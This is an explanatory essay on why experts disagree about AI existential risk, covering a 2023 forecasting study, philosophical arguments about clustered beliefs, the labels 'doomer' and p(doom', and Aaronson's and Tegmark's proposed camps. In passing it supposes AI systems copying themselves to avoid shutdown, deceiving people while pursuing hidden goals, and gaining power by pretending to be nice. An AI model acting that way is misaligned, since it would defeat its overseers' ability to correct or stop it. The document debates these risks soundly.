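Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked people who disagreed strongly to work out why. In April and May 2023 the researchers, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by members of the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

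The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. At the start, the median concerned participant gave AI a 25 percent chance of causing one by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.10 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The debate contributed little to this small convergence, since many participants said that other things had changed their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

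Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations, and its absence would reassure the concerned participants. Yet the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow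 the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5 percent.

One reason for such a small effect is mathematical. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the crux turns out one way. That answer would raise her estimate to 3.37 percent, and the other would lower it to 0.41 percent:

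0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.

Even the alarming answer would leave the sceptic far below the concerned group's 20 percent. Another difficulty was that the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants cared most about questions on alignment progress, whereas the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

The third explanation was that the groups disagreed about the more distant future, but their views of it were closer than their p(doom) figures suggested. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with a median of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. If a catastrophe requires AI of this kind, dividing each group's p(doom) by its median gives the approximate chance it gave to catastrophe once powerful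 AI arrives. This is about 23 percent for the concerned group and about 0.13 percent for the sceptics, so nearly all of the disagreement was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including a halving of the human population. But the two groups expected very different timelines. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

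The researchers also asked whether the groups differed in their worldviews beyond AI. They found that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and often started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

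"Sceptic" was also a misleading label for some of these people. Many thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. One of them saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25 percent chance.

Because Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people with opposing views, the experiment can't show that experts in general form two groups. It does show that a large disagreement between informed people can survive weeks of argument. Its numbers are also from 2023, when the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to what they asked for than anything available then, although it isn't the test they specified.

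### Does one belief require another?

One explanation for packages is that the beliefs in them depend on each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their own view and *AI 2027* rest on very different accounts of how technology changes society, so anyone who combines parts of the two may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

Their own account depends on the claim that improving an AI's technical design doesn't remove the outside obstacles to its influence, such as regulations and working habits. This claim supports both their expectation that AI will affect the economy gradually and their relative calm about self-improving AI. Someone who accepts it but still expects self-improving AI to transform the economy in a year or two has to explain how the AI would get past those obstacles.

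The claim also helps to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor think that Scott Alexander talked past them on recursive self-improvement, as he had on forecasting. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement a crux and was surprised that they had hardly mentioned it. They had said little because they think it wouldn't remove the obstacles that matter. They also won't provide detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045, because they think such forecasts make sense only within the other worldview. The *AI 2027* team considers this a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer Alexander point by point, for fear of talking past him in turn. They report more success with moderated conversations.

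Narayanan and Kapoor's argument explains well why some combinations of beliefs are rare, but it explains less well why two packages should dominate, because many coherent worldviews are logically possible. Even in their own package, the economic case and the safety case are separable.

Their warning about hodgepodges also doesn't apply to people who are unsure. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to the normal-technology account and a 30 percent chance to *AI 2027* is undecided between the two accounts rather than mixing them, and her p(doom) will be somewhere between those of the two sides' supporters. If many experts think this way, their survey answers will be spread along a continuous scale even if there are only two coherent worldviews.

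The main alternative is that people absorb opinions from those around them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one highly informative crux for each group was whether its members' own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect deference, but the researchers thought participants would more likely treat a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence.

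Field's alternative explanation is that many sceptics don't know the literature. He asked respondents about "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the subject well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off misbehaving AIs, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But this correlation could also arise if people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which would have been too weak to appear as a link in his diagram. He also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, and found no significant change in their opinions. He took this as a sign that their worldviews are robust, but a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of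 whether knowledge changes minds.

### Joshi's argument about packaged beliefs

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) that holding a package of opinions should make people suspicious of themselves. His examples come from American politics.

1. Americans' opinions on many political questions cluster around two camps.
2. Many of these questions are orthogonal, which means that an answer to one doesn't commit a person to any particular answer to the others.
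3. A partisan who accepts her side's whole package is justified only if her side is reliable on the questions that divide the camps.
4. If her side is reliable on those questions, the other side must be anti-reliable, meaning that it gets them wrong more consistently than someone who guesses.
5. It is hard to find a psychologically plausible reason why a large group would be anti-reliable on many orthogonal questions.

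He concludes that such a partisan should be less confident in her package of views and could, for instance, seek out the evidence the other side relies on.

Joshi supports the premise about clustering with a survey in which Simon Cullen asked 406 online participants about nine political claims. Opinions on the minimum wage correlated at .441 with opinions on whether the police unfairly target African Americans. The correlation was .381 for carbon taxes and same-sex marriage, and .544 in absolute value for abortion and same-sex marriage, where a link is less surprising. A single component accounted for 44.2 percent of the variation in the answers. This is good evidence of a left-right scale, but on its own it doesn't show that there are two separate groups. By the formula in the earlier illustration, correlations of this size put people on the same side of two questions only 62 to 68 percent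 of the time. Even in American politics, which most observers regard as deeply divided, many people combine views from both sides.

Joshi's example of a hard physics quiz illustrates the premise that the other side must be anti-reliable. Physicists would mostly get the answers right, so their answers would cluster together. Everyone else would guess, so their answers would be scattered. A second cluster of people who gave the opposite answer to every question would have to be doing worse than guessing. A single mistake can cause this when the questions are related. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every calculation about a landing wrong. But no single mistake like that would explain errors about abortion, guns and the minimum wage.

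Critics could reply that the questions aren't orthogonal, because one moral principle connects them. Joshi considers the principle that helping the worst-off matters most. He replies that people who share it can still disagree about whether a minimum wage helps the poor or puts them out of work, so the principle doesn't produce a package by itself. He accepts that packaged opinions would raise no special problem if one principle explained everything the camps disagree about. He therefore exempts people such as libertarians and Marxists, whose opinions might plausibly follow from one core principle.

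The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, rejects the premise about anti-reliability. He points out that the two camps agree about a great deal, such as whether slavery should be legal, so even a camp that was wrong on every disputed question could be reliable overall. He also describes a model in which clusters are a good sign. Suppose many people think independently and each has a 60 percent chance of answering each of ten political questions correctly. The chance that any one of them gets all ten right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent, but the fully correct set of answers is still the most common one. Out of 10,000 such people, about 60 would get everything right, compared with about 40 for any particular set of answers with one mistake.

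If other people then copy opinion leaders, they will form clusters of their own. Someone at the core of one of two clusters should therefore think there is about a 50 percent chance that she is right about everything, up from 0.6 percent. However, in Hedden's model her confidence in her answer to any single disputed question should fall from 60 percent to about 50 percent, unless she has further evidence about which cluster copied its opinions. The model assumes that independent thinkers do better than chance on every question. This is harder to defend for forecasts about superintelligence, because nobody has a record of predicting such events.

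Finnur Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, offers another reply by explaining how rational people could come to hold packages of unrelated opinions. Suppose Ana believes that advanced AI would resist shutdown, and Ben disagrees. Ana must think that Ben reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence. Either gives her some reason to trust him less on another subject, such as whether chatbots harm teenagers. If Carl agrees with her about shutdown, she has no such reason to doubt him, so she will move closer to Carl's opinion on chatbots than to Ben's. If enough people reason like this, opinions on the two subjects will correlate even though neither is evidence for the other.

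Dellsén thinks this also answers Joshi. The other side could be wrong on many subjects because its news sources are poor, without any strange psychology. People can also trust their own side without thinking it is always right, just as they sensibly trust a weather forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly argues that people trust their own side more because they infer that its members are more likely to be right, not out of loyalty.

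Dellsén thinks the result is harmful, because groups that distrust each other stop learning from each other. He also discusses the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer simulations, in which people were more likely to copy neighbours who already resembled them. Under some assumptions, a simulated community of 10,000 ended up with only about two groups. Packages of views can therefore form without anyone designing them and without any logical connection between the views.

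### Opinions that logic links and opinions that it doesn't

Joshi's argument is a reason to doubt only some packages in the AI debate, depending on how closely the opinions in each are connected. Hedden's definition of orthogonal questions is useful for judging this. Two questions are orthogonal if taking a position on one creates no rational pressure to take a position on the other, and such pressure can be strong or weak.

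The opinions that make up Field's two perspectives are closely connected. If future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, they have no reason to resist shutdown, and a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI becomes much less likely. Someone who is wrong about whether AIs will have goals will probably be wrong about the other questions too, just as an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get the calculations that depend on it wrong. We should therefore expect these opinions to correlate even without any social cause.

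The link between fearing extinction and wanting a slowdown is weaker. The fear is a reason to slow down, but whether it is sufficient depends on disputed facts, such as what China would do and whether regulators are competent. As Joshi argues about the minimum wage, people who share a principle can disagree about whether a policy serves it. If nearly everyone who feared extinction also supported the same law, the fear alone wouldn't explain their agreement.

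Other opinions have hardly any logical connection. Whether AI could wipe out humanity has little bearing on whether companies should pay authors for the books they use as training data. Someone whose firm opinions on both questions, and on a dozen others about AI, all match her friends' opinions has the problem Joshi describes. She may still be right, but she should check whether she has heard the best arguments against each opinion.

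Researchers could use this distinction to test why opinions cluster, by asking experts some questions whose answers are logically linked and some whose answers aren't. If opinions cluster mainly because the beliefs depend on each other, only the linked answers should correlate strongly. If people mainly absorb opinions from friends and colleagues, the unlinked answers should correlate too. The closest thing to such a test so far is Field's statement about moral patients. An AI could deserve moral concern whether or not it was dangerous, and answers to that statement barely correlated with answers to the others. This is mild evidence against the view that AI experts simply absorb a whole package, but it comes from one question in a small survey.

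## How a label can turn an opinion into an identity

Friends can absorb opinions from each other without anyone naming the group. Many people who worry about AI think that a name makes matters worse, and they object in particular to "doomer". Their argument, which they apply even to speakers who mean no insult, has three premises:

1. Calling someone a doomer turns "I believe this because of the evidence I've seen" into a lasting property of the person.
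2. People reason badly about anything that is part of their identity.
3. The word itself does some of the damage, so people would reason better if they stopped using it.

The premise about identity comes from *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), in which the investor and essayist Paul Graham tried to explain why arguments about politics and religion so rarely get anywhere. He thought people can't argue fruitfully about something that is part of their identity, and advised readers to let as few things into their identity as possible.

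In the AI debate, the worry is that people who think in terms of doomers and non-doomers will discuss each other instead of the evidence, because a person is easier to dismiss than an argument. The labels also make it harder to change one's mind. A researcher whose friends all think of themselves as doomers may hesitate to tell them that her p(doom) has fallen to 2 percent, and even a colleague's look of surprise could keep her quiet.

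Some people agree that the debate has become tribal but blame social media, where users perform for their followers. They expect that dropping the word "doomer" would change almost nothing, and they could be right even if labels do harden opinions.

Another objection is that the argument would count against nearly every name for a group, including "effective altruist". Opponents of the label "doomer" reply that effective altruists chose their name, and that it describes a broad outlook that people seldom give up quickly. A forecast about AI should change whenever the evidence does, so a name that makes it sound permanent does more harm.

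### A word with several meanings

Part of the problem with "doomer" is that listeners can't tell which opinion it refers to. When one opponent of the word asked a few people at a party what it meant, some said it meant someone with a p(doom) of about 80 percent or more, while others said it meant anyone seriously worried about AI, even with a p(doom) of 5 percent. A third definition was based on whom a person associated with, and covered the researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

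AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a guide for newcomers, describes several views that the label covers. Some people called doomers think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, as do many researchers and heads of AI companies. Others, including Yudkowsky, think extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The word can also mean someone who thinks extinction is inevitable and that trying to prevent it is pointless. People often use it this way about climate change, but few who worry about AI are so fatalistic.

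The label's different meanings help explain why Amodei rejects it. AFP's journalists could be right to call him a doomer if they meant only that he takes the danger seriously, and he could still truthfully deny thinking that doom is inevitable.

According to AISafety.info, people occasionally use "doomer" for someone who expects AI to put artists out of work, or even for someone who thinks AI is doomed to remain weak. Many people who fear extinction from AI are optimistic about most other technology, so it is wrong to assume they oppose progress.

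### Who calls whom a doomer

Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget in *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in that scene call themselves a doomer. In the same article, Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word "a group signifier". He thought that using it marks the speaker as a member of e/acc and the person described as a member of the enemy group.

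Green's account fits only some speakers. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused the doomers of doing their best to accelerate the technology they warned about, a complaint an accelerationist would be unlikely to make. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used the word to attack newspapers for spreading panic. Some staff at AI safety organisations in Berkeley have used "doomer" among themselves, without contempt, for a set of views they considered real.

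Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, writes that opponents coined the term "doomer", but that some of the people it describes have adopted it because they have no better name. He criticises these people, doesn't think superintelligence is coming soon, and apologises for his rudeness in using the word. Kaplan may not have met those who adopted it, or they may have adopted it after he spoke. Either way, a speaker's use of "doomer" isn't reliable evidence of which side they are on.

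### p(doom) as a badge

Some people who fear extinction make the same complaint about a term from their own side. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that p(doom) has become a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs to a group. He says some people use a high number to signal membership, and others celebrate when someone in power mentions the term. He thinks this helps opponents treat all "doomers" as one group, which they can dismiss as soon as one member argues badly. King describes the post as "complete speculation" based on many arguments on Twitter.

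Yudkowsky has complained that p(doom) works as "some sort of weird astrological sign". In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he recalls that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading guesses about AI's arrival date at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom)s. A reader replied that this was a predictable result of Yudkowsky's essay *Death with Dignity*, which discussed humanity's chances of survival in terms of odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about improving the odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

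Trading p(doom) numbers can also make people who agree appear to disagree. One reply to King's post gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take control of the future away from humanity. Alice counts that as doom and reports 90 percent. Bob counts only extinction, which he thinks unlikely, and reports 5 percent. Sorting people by p(doom) would put them in opposing camps.

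Defenders of p(doom) answer that ordinary words leave even more unclear. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her p(doom) while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent. Another optimist might have meant less than 1 percent. Comparing numbers can also show where a disagreement starts. In a debate about AI policy, Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1 percent. The host thought this gap explained most of their differences.

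Yudkowsky would prefer to ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The answers would show more about how a person thinks the danger works. But critics object that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means, and that several measures might be enough together even if none would be enough alone. A smaller change would be to ask for two estimates, one of the overall risk and one of the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present methods.

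A person's p(doom) can be both a sign of group membership and a sincere estimate. If it only signalled membership, evidence and argument shouldn't change it, but several of the concerned participants in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered theirs.

### Does a noun make an opinion look permanent?

Psychologists have tested part of the claim that a label turns an opinion into a property of the person. In a 1999 study, Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told 115 children aged five and seven about invented characters, such as a girl called Rose who eats a lot of carrots. Half then heard that Rose "is a carrot-eater", and the rest that she "eats carrots whenever she can". The children who heard the noun were more likely to think that Rose's habit would last and would hold in different circumstances.

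Adults make similar inferences. In a 2004 study by Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji, people judged someone's preference to be stronger and more stable when a noun described it, as in "Susan is a chocolate-eater". They also rated their own preferences as stronger after describing them with nouns. These results make it plausible that "she's a doomer" sounds more permanent than "she thinks AI might kill us". But liking carrots is different from holding a disputed belief, and neither study tested whether labels made anyone less willing to listen to arguments.

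Whether nouns change what people do is much less clear. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported experiments in which Americans answered a short survey just before an election. The survey asked some people how important it was "to vote" and others how important it was "to be a voter". The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted. In California in 2008, turnout was 81.8 percent among people who read the verb and 95.5 percent among those who read the noun. In New Jersey the following year, the figures were 79.0 percent and 89.9 percent.

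These are very large effects for such a small change in wording, and the samples were small. The California experiment had 88 participants, 44 in each group, and the difference came to six extra voters.

Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014 with a much larger sample of voters in primary elections. They found almost no difference, and both surveys did less for turnout than a shorter, ordinary reminder to vote. Bryan and colleagues objected that low-interest primaries were a poor test, because few people would care about being a voter in them. They later reanalysed data from another replication attempt and argued that the effect appeared under reasonable choices of method. The dispute continues, but an effect that depends so heavily on the election and the analysis can't support strong claims about AI.

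"Voter" is also a name most people are happy to have, whereas "doomer" is usually an insult. If Bryan is right that people act to earn an attractive name, they might also try to avoid an unattractive one. A person who dislikes being called a doomer might start to state her views more cautiously, which is nearly the opposite of becoming entrenched.

### Identity and bad reasoning

People can favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. In a 1971 study by Henri Tajfel and colleagues, 48 schoolboys in Bristol said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters said they were grouping the boys by taste, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only their group and a code number. Most favoured their own group, and they often gave it less money than they could have so that it would finish further ahead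 of the other group.

Later researchers have found the same tendency in many settings, but it is usually modest. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and colleagues found that people cooperate about a third of a standard deviation more with members of their own group. This shows that labels can affect generosity, but the argument against the label "doomer" depends on labels affecting reasoning.

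In experiments published in 2003, Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which policy their party supported, they followed the party almost regardless of the policy's content, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them.

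Political scientists disagree about whether such behaviour is irrational. A student who knows little about welfare may reasonably treat her party's support as evidence, as Dellsén's account of trust would predict. There is also good evidence against the strongest form of Graham's claim. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock compared dozens of survey experiments and found that when people on opposite sides receive the same information, their views generally shift in the same direction and by similar amounts. The gap between them remains, but both sides still respond to evidence.

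Opinions can become identities quickly. Sara Hobolt, Thomas Leeper and James Tilley studied Britain after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and found that people identified strongly as Leavers or Remainers, stereotyped the other side and judged the economy according to their own side. Few voters had thought of themselves in these terms a few years earlier. But the names came into use with a bitter national campaign, so the study can't show how much the names contributed.

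Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of AI labels. Field's survey measured opinions about AI, not the effects of labels. Researchers could test those effects cheaply by describing the same scientist to some readers as "a doomer" and to others as someone who gives AI a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, then asking both groups how likely she is to change her mind and whether they would read her arguments. Until then, the case against the word "doomer" rests on analogies with studies of carrots, voters and welfare policies.

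### The looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower way in which classifying people can change them. In *Making Up People* (1986) and later work, he contrasted people with things such as quarks, which behave the same way whatever physicists call them. People who learn how they have been classified may change their behaviour until it no longer fits the description. Experts then revise the description, and the new version affects people in turn. Hacking called this a looping effect.

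Ian Hacking's best-known example of a label changing the people it describes is multiple personality disorder. In the early 1970s, psychiatrists thought it extremely rare, and a typical patient had two or three personalities. As doctors, television programmes and support groups spread the idea, many more people received the diagnosis. Hacking reports that within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. He thought the patients had learned a new way to be unwell, and that their doctors then treated the results as discoveries about the illness. He didn't accuse the patients of pretending.

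According to Landau-Taylor, most of the people who fear extinction from AI first called their cause "AI safety". Others with smaller concerns, such as biased algorithms, took up the same name, so the original group moved to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened again. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which didn't catch on. Landau-Taylor writes that members now agree on no name, which left "doomer" as the only one that most people understand.

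This isn't yet a looping effect in Hacking's sense, because the names changed but the opinions, as far as anyone knows, didn't. The label could complete the loop by driving moderates out of the debate. Suppose 100 researchers fear an AI catastrophe and 20 of them want a worldwide halt. If half of the other 80 stop speaking in public to avoid being called doomers, 20 of the remaining 60 want a halt, so the share has risen from 20 to 33 percent although nobody has changed their mind. Journalists would then have better grounds for describing doomers as people who want to halt AI, which would give the remaining moderates another reason to keep quiet.

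Nobody has shown that labels are turning opinions about AI risk into identities. The effect is also probably weaker than in Hacking's psychiatric cases, where doctors had the authority to diagnose people and patients needed the diagnosis to get treatment, because nobody needs to be officially classified as a doomer.

### What researchers found about climate labels

The closest case researchers have studied is climate change, where "denier" and "alarmist" play much the same part as "accelerationist" and "doomer". Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, reviewed the academic literature on such labels. They argue that the labels both reflect and add to the debate's hostility, because people use them to exclude and dismiss participants of all kinds. They also criticise the many scholars who have responded to crude labels by inventing more detailed ones, arguing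 that this diverts attention from why people hold their opinions.

Howarth and Sharman's *Deniers vs alarmists*, in The Conversation, gives examples of labels from several sides. Politicians have attacked "flat-earth climate sceptics", and some people have proposed calling anyone who uses the word "denier" a "global warming Nazi". Howarth told Energy Live News, in *Climate change labels confuse the debate* (2015), that labels make the debate look polarised partly because none exist for people in the middle or for those who take no part. The AI debate likewise has no familiar label for someone who gives catastrophe a 3 percent chance and wants modest regulation, so people with that view are easy to leave out of accounts of the debate.

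Their paper reviews and interprets other people's work. It doesn't compare a debate that uses labels with a similar one that doesn't, so it can't show whether dropping the labels would reduce hostility. Americans were already deeply divided over climate policy for reasons that had little to do with vocabulary, including party loyalty and the interests of energy companies.

Some editors have also concluded that a harsher label can be more accurate. The Conversation's *Climate sceptic or climate denier* reports that the *Guardian* replaced "climate sceptic" with "climate denier" in its style guide, among changes its editor defended as scientifically precise. Scepticism means withholding belief until the evidence is good enough, and the evidence for man-made warming is overwhelming.

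Some people have suggested "AI risk denier" as a counterpart to "doomer", but the label is contentious because it compares AI risk with climate change. Critics say that climate scientists have an immense number of measurements, whereas the case for an AI catastrophe depends much more on argument. Supporters reply that anyone certain that AI poses no danger is also making a confident claim without much evidence. This is a fair criticism of people who are certain, but "denier" would also cover people who have weighed the arguments and think the risk is small.

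### Finding another word

Many people who use "doomer" would give it up for a good replacement. They argue that a well-funded political movement will get a short name whether it wants one or not, so its members should choose one. Opponents of the word suggest spelling out the opinion, as in "people who think extinction is more than 80 percent likely". They see the length as an advantage because it makes talking about people slightly more trouble than talking about evidence, but headline writers would probably still want a shorter term.

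The shorter labels all have problems. "AI pessimist" sounds neutral, but it would include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who severely criticise both the AI industry and warnings about extinction. "MIRI-style pessimist" is more exact, but few newspaper readers would understand it. It describes people who have a high p(doom), expect AI to become dangerous before it has had much effect on the world, and think that advanced systems will pursue their goals very rationally.

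AISafety.info describes Rob Bensinger's attempt to classify people by their p(doom). He calls them "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2 percent, "AGI-wary" from about 2 to 20 percent, "AGI-alarmed" from about 20 to 80 percent and "AGI-grim" above that. He also proposes separate terms for what people think should be done, because "doomer" mixes that up with how likely they think doom is. His scheme is much clearer, but it would still divide a continuous scale into types of people. Someone whose estimate fell from 25 to 15 percent would go from alarmed to wary, while someone whose estimate fell from 75 to 25 percent would stay alarmed. None of these terms has become widely used.

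Groups have sometimes overcome an insulting label by adopting it. A journalist at the *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, and within a few years the campaigners had made it the title of their newspaper. In ten experiments published in 2013, Adam Galinsky and colleagues found that people who applied a derogatory group label to themselves felt more powerful, that observers saw them as more powerful, and that the label then seemed less negative.

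Adopting "doomer" might therefore make it less insulting, but it wouldn't address the worry that names turn forecasts into identities, which applies equally to names people choose for themselves. When the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope promoted "AI optimism" as a label for people who think AI will be fairly easy to control, one critic asked them not to invent tribes. He said most people who had thought hard about AI risk didn't see themselves as belonging to an optimist or a pessimist community. Another commenter answered that the effective altruist and rationalist communities were already pessimistic, whether or not their members used the word, and that refusing to turn a description into an identity doesn't make the description false. Both could be right, because a community can be gloomier than average without thinking of itself as the gloomy side. It is more likely to start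 thinking that way once somebody asks its members which side they are on, as Tegmark did in 2025.

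## The 2025 dispute over two camps within AI safety

Tegmark's question started the best-documented dispute over sorting people in the AI debate into camps. An earlier attempt to divide the people who worry about AI into two groups had drawn many of the same objections.

### Orthodox and reform

In November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Aaronson named two camps of people who worry about AI after branches of Judaism. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was about halfway through a year of safety research at OpenAI. Critics often called the worry about AI a religion, with prophets and a prophecy of the end times. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson joked that, if so, it was now large enough to have a "Reform" branch alongside the "Orthodox" one of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He listed eight differences between the two branches.

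| Question | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What will decide humanity's fate? | The actions of a few elite engineers | AI together with everything else, such as a war over Taiwan |
| Is public outreach worthwhile? | Only to a limited extent | Yes, it is close to a moral duty |
| What is the main danger? | A deceptive AI with goals of its own | That, but at least as much people who use AI as a weapon |
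| Is research on existing systems useful? | Not very | Yes, as one of the only ways to test safety ideas |
| How fast could disaster come? | Within hours or days of an AI seeming harmless | Slowly, with decades of warning |
| Should someone take drastic action, a "pivotal act", to stop anyone building a dangerous AI? | Perhaps | It might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent |
| What about mainstream science? | It is too slow, so safety researchers should reject its norms | Safety researchers need its support |
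| How much could intelligence achieve alone? | Enough to take over the world | Less, because an AI would need electricity, machines and probably human allies |

Aaronson wrote "we Reform AI-riskers" throughout the list. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, objected that the names made one side sound old and conformist and the other sound like the repair of something broken, and that Aaronson had joined the side with the better name. They called this "a powerful approach for waging ideological warfare". The religious terms also made it easy to dismiss both sides at once. One reader of Aaronson's blog liked the analogy because he thought that, as in Judaism, both sides were wrong.

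Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied on behalf of the orthodox. He thought Aaronson's first four contrasts were lopsided but basically right, and the other four unfair. He said that even Yudkowsky had often talked about a period of six months, not hours or days, and that the orthodox also feared a pivotal act might backfire and would love to have mainstream scientists on board. They knew that a hostile AI would need a power supply, but thought a clever one could get it fairly easily, for example by pretending to be nice. Kokotajlo suggested that the crux might be how hard it would be for such an AI to find human allies. Half of Aaronson's account of the orthodox therefore failed the recognition test, at least with Kokotajlo, but correcting it produced a more precise question.

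Other readers checked which side they were on. One commenter on the blog counted five reform answers, two orthodox ones and one that was neither. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with six statements from one side and two from the other. These scores are weak evidence of a leaning, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the eight questions would get a split at least as lopsided as six to two about 29 percent of the time. Two volunteers also can't show how common mixed views are, especially since people who fitted one side perfectly had less reason to post their scores.

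The reader with the six–two split later conceded that opinions probably do cluster, sometimes for good reasons. For example, people who expect advanced AI to come from larger versions of present systems have more reason to study those systems. The reader still objected to representing each cluster by a single point. Even without group loyalty, people might drift towards whichever point was closer to their own view because it came to mind more easily. In a young field, this could narrow the range of ideas that researchers explore and draw attention away from disagreements that neither list mentions.

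Aaronson's division had defenders too. One argued that it would stop outsiders thinking of AI safety researchers as a single camp, while insiders would notice that they agreed with both sides and realise the picture was simplified. *Benefits Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox Reform Framing* suggested that the reform option might let people take the arguments seriously without feeling they had joined something too radical.

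Aaronson later made the term less divisive. In slides for a talk in Montenegro, also titled *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) placed it between "AI ethics", which is concerned with dystopia, and "AI alignment", which is concerned with extinction. He advised, "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" Someone could follow this research strategy while agreeing with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else.

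### Tegmark's camps and the superintelligence statement

Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, posted on LessWrong in October 2025, that people who identified with AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. People in camp A, "Race to superintelligence safely", argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. They may think it inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation, China or "Moloch", a nickname for competition that pushes everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. People in camp B, "Don't race to superintelligence", argue that racing would be bad because nobody could control the result, or because it could lead to tyranny, human disempowerment or extinction.

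Tegmark wanted to replace a cruder division. He said most people, including top decision-makers, thought everyone was either for AI or against it, and often asked him whether he was "a boomer or a doomer". His camp B isn't against AI in general. He argued that binding safety standards, combined with market forces, would lead to powerful but controllable tools that could cure diseases and raise productivity.

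His post also promoted the Statement on Superintelligence, which his Future of Life Institute had just published. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tegmark wrote that people from both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, whereas the new one "conveniently separates the two groups". He had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the new statement, and none had done so.

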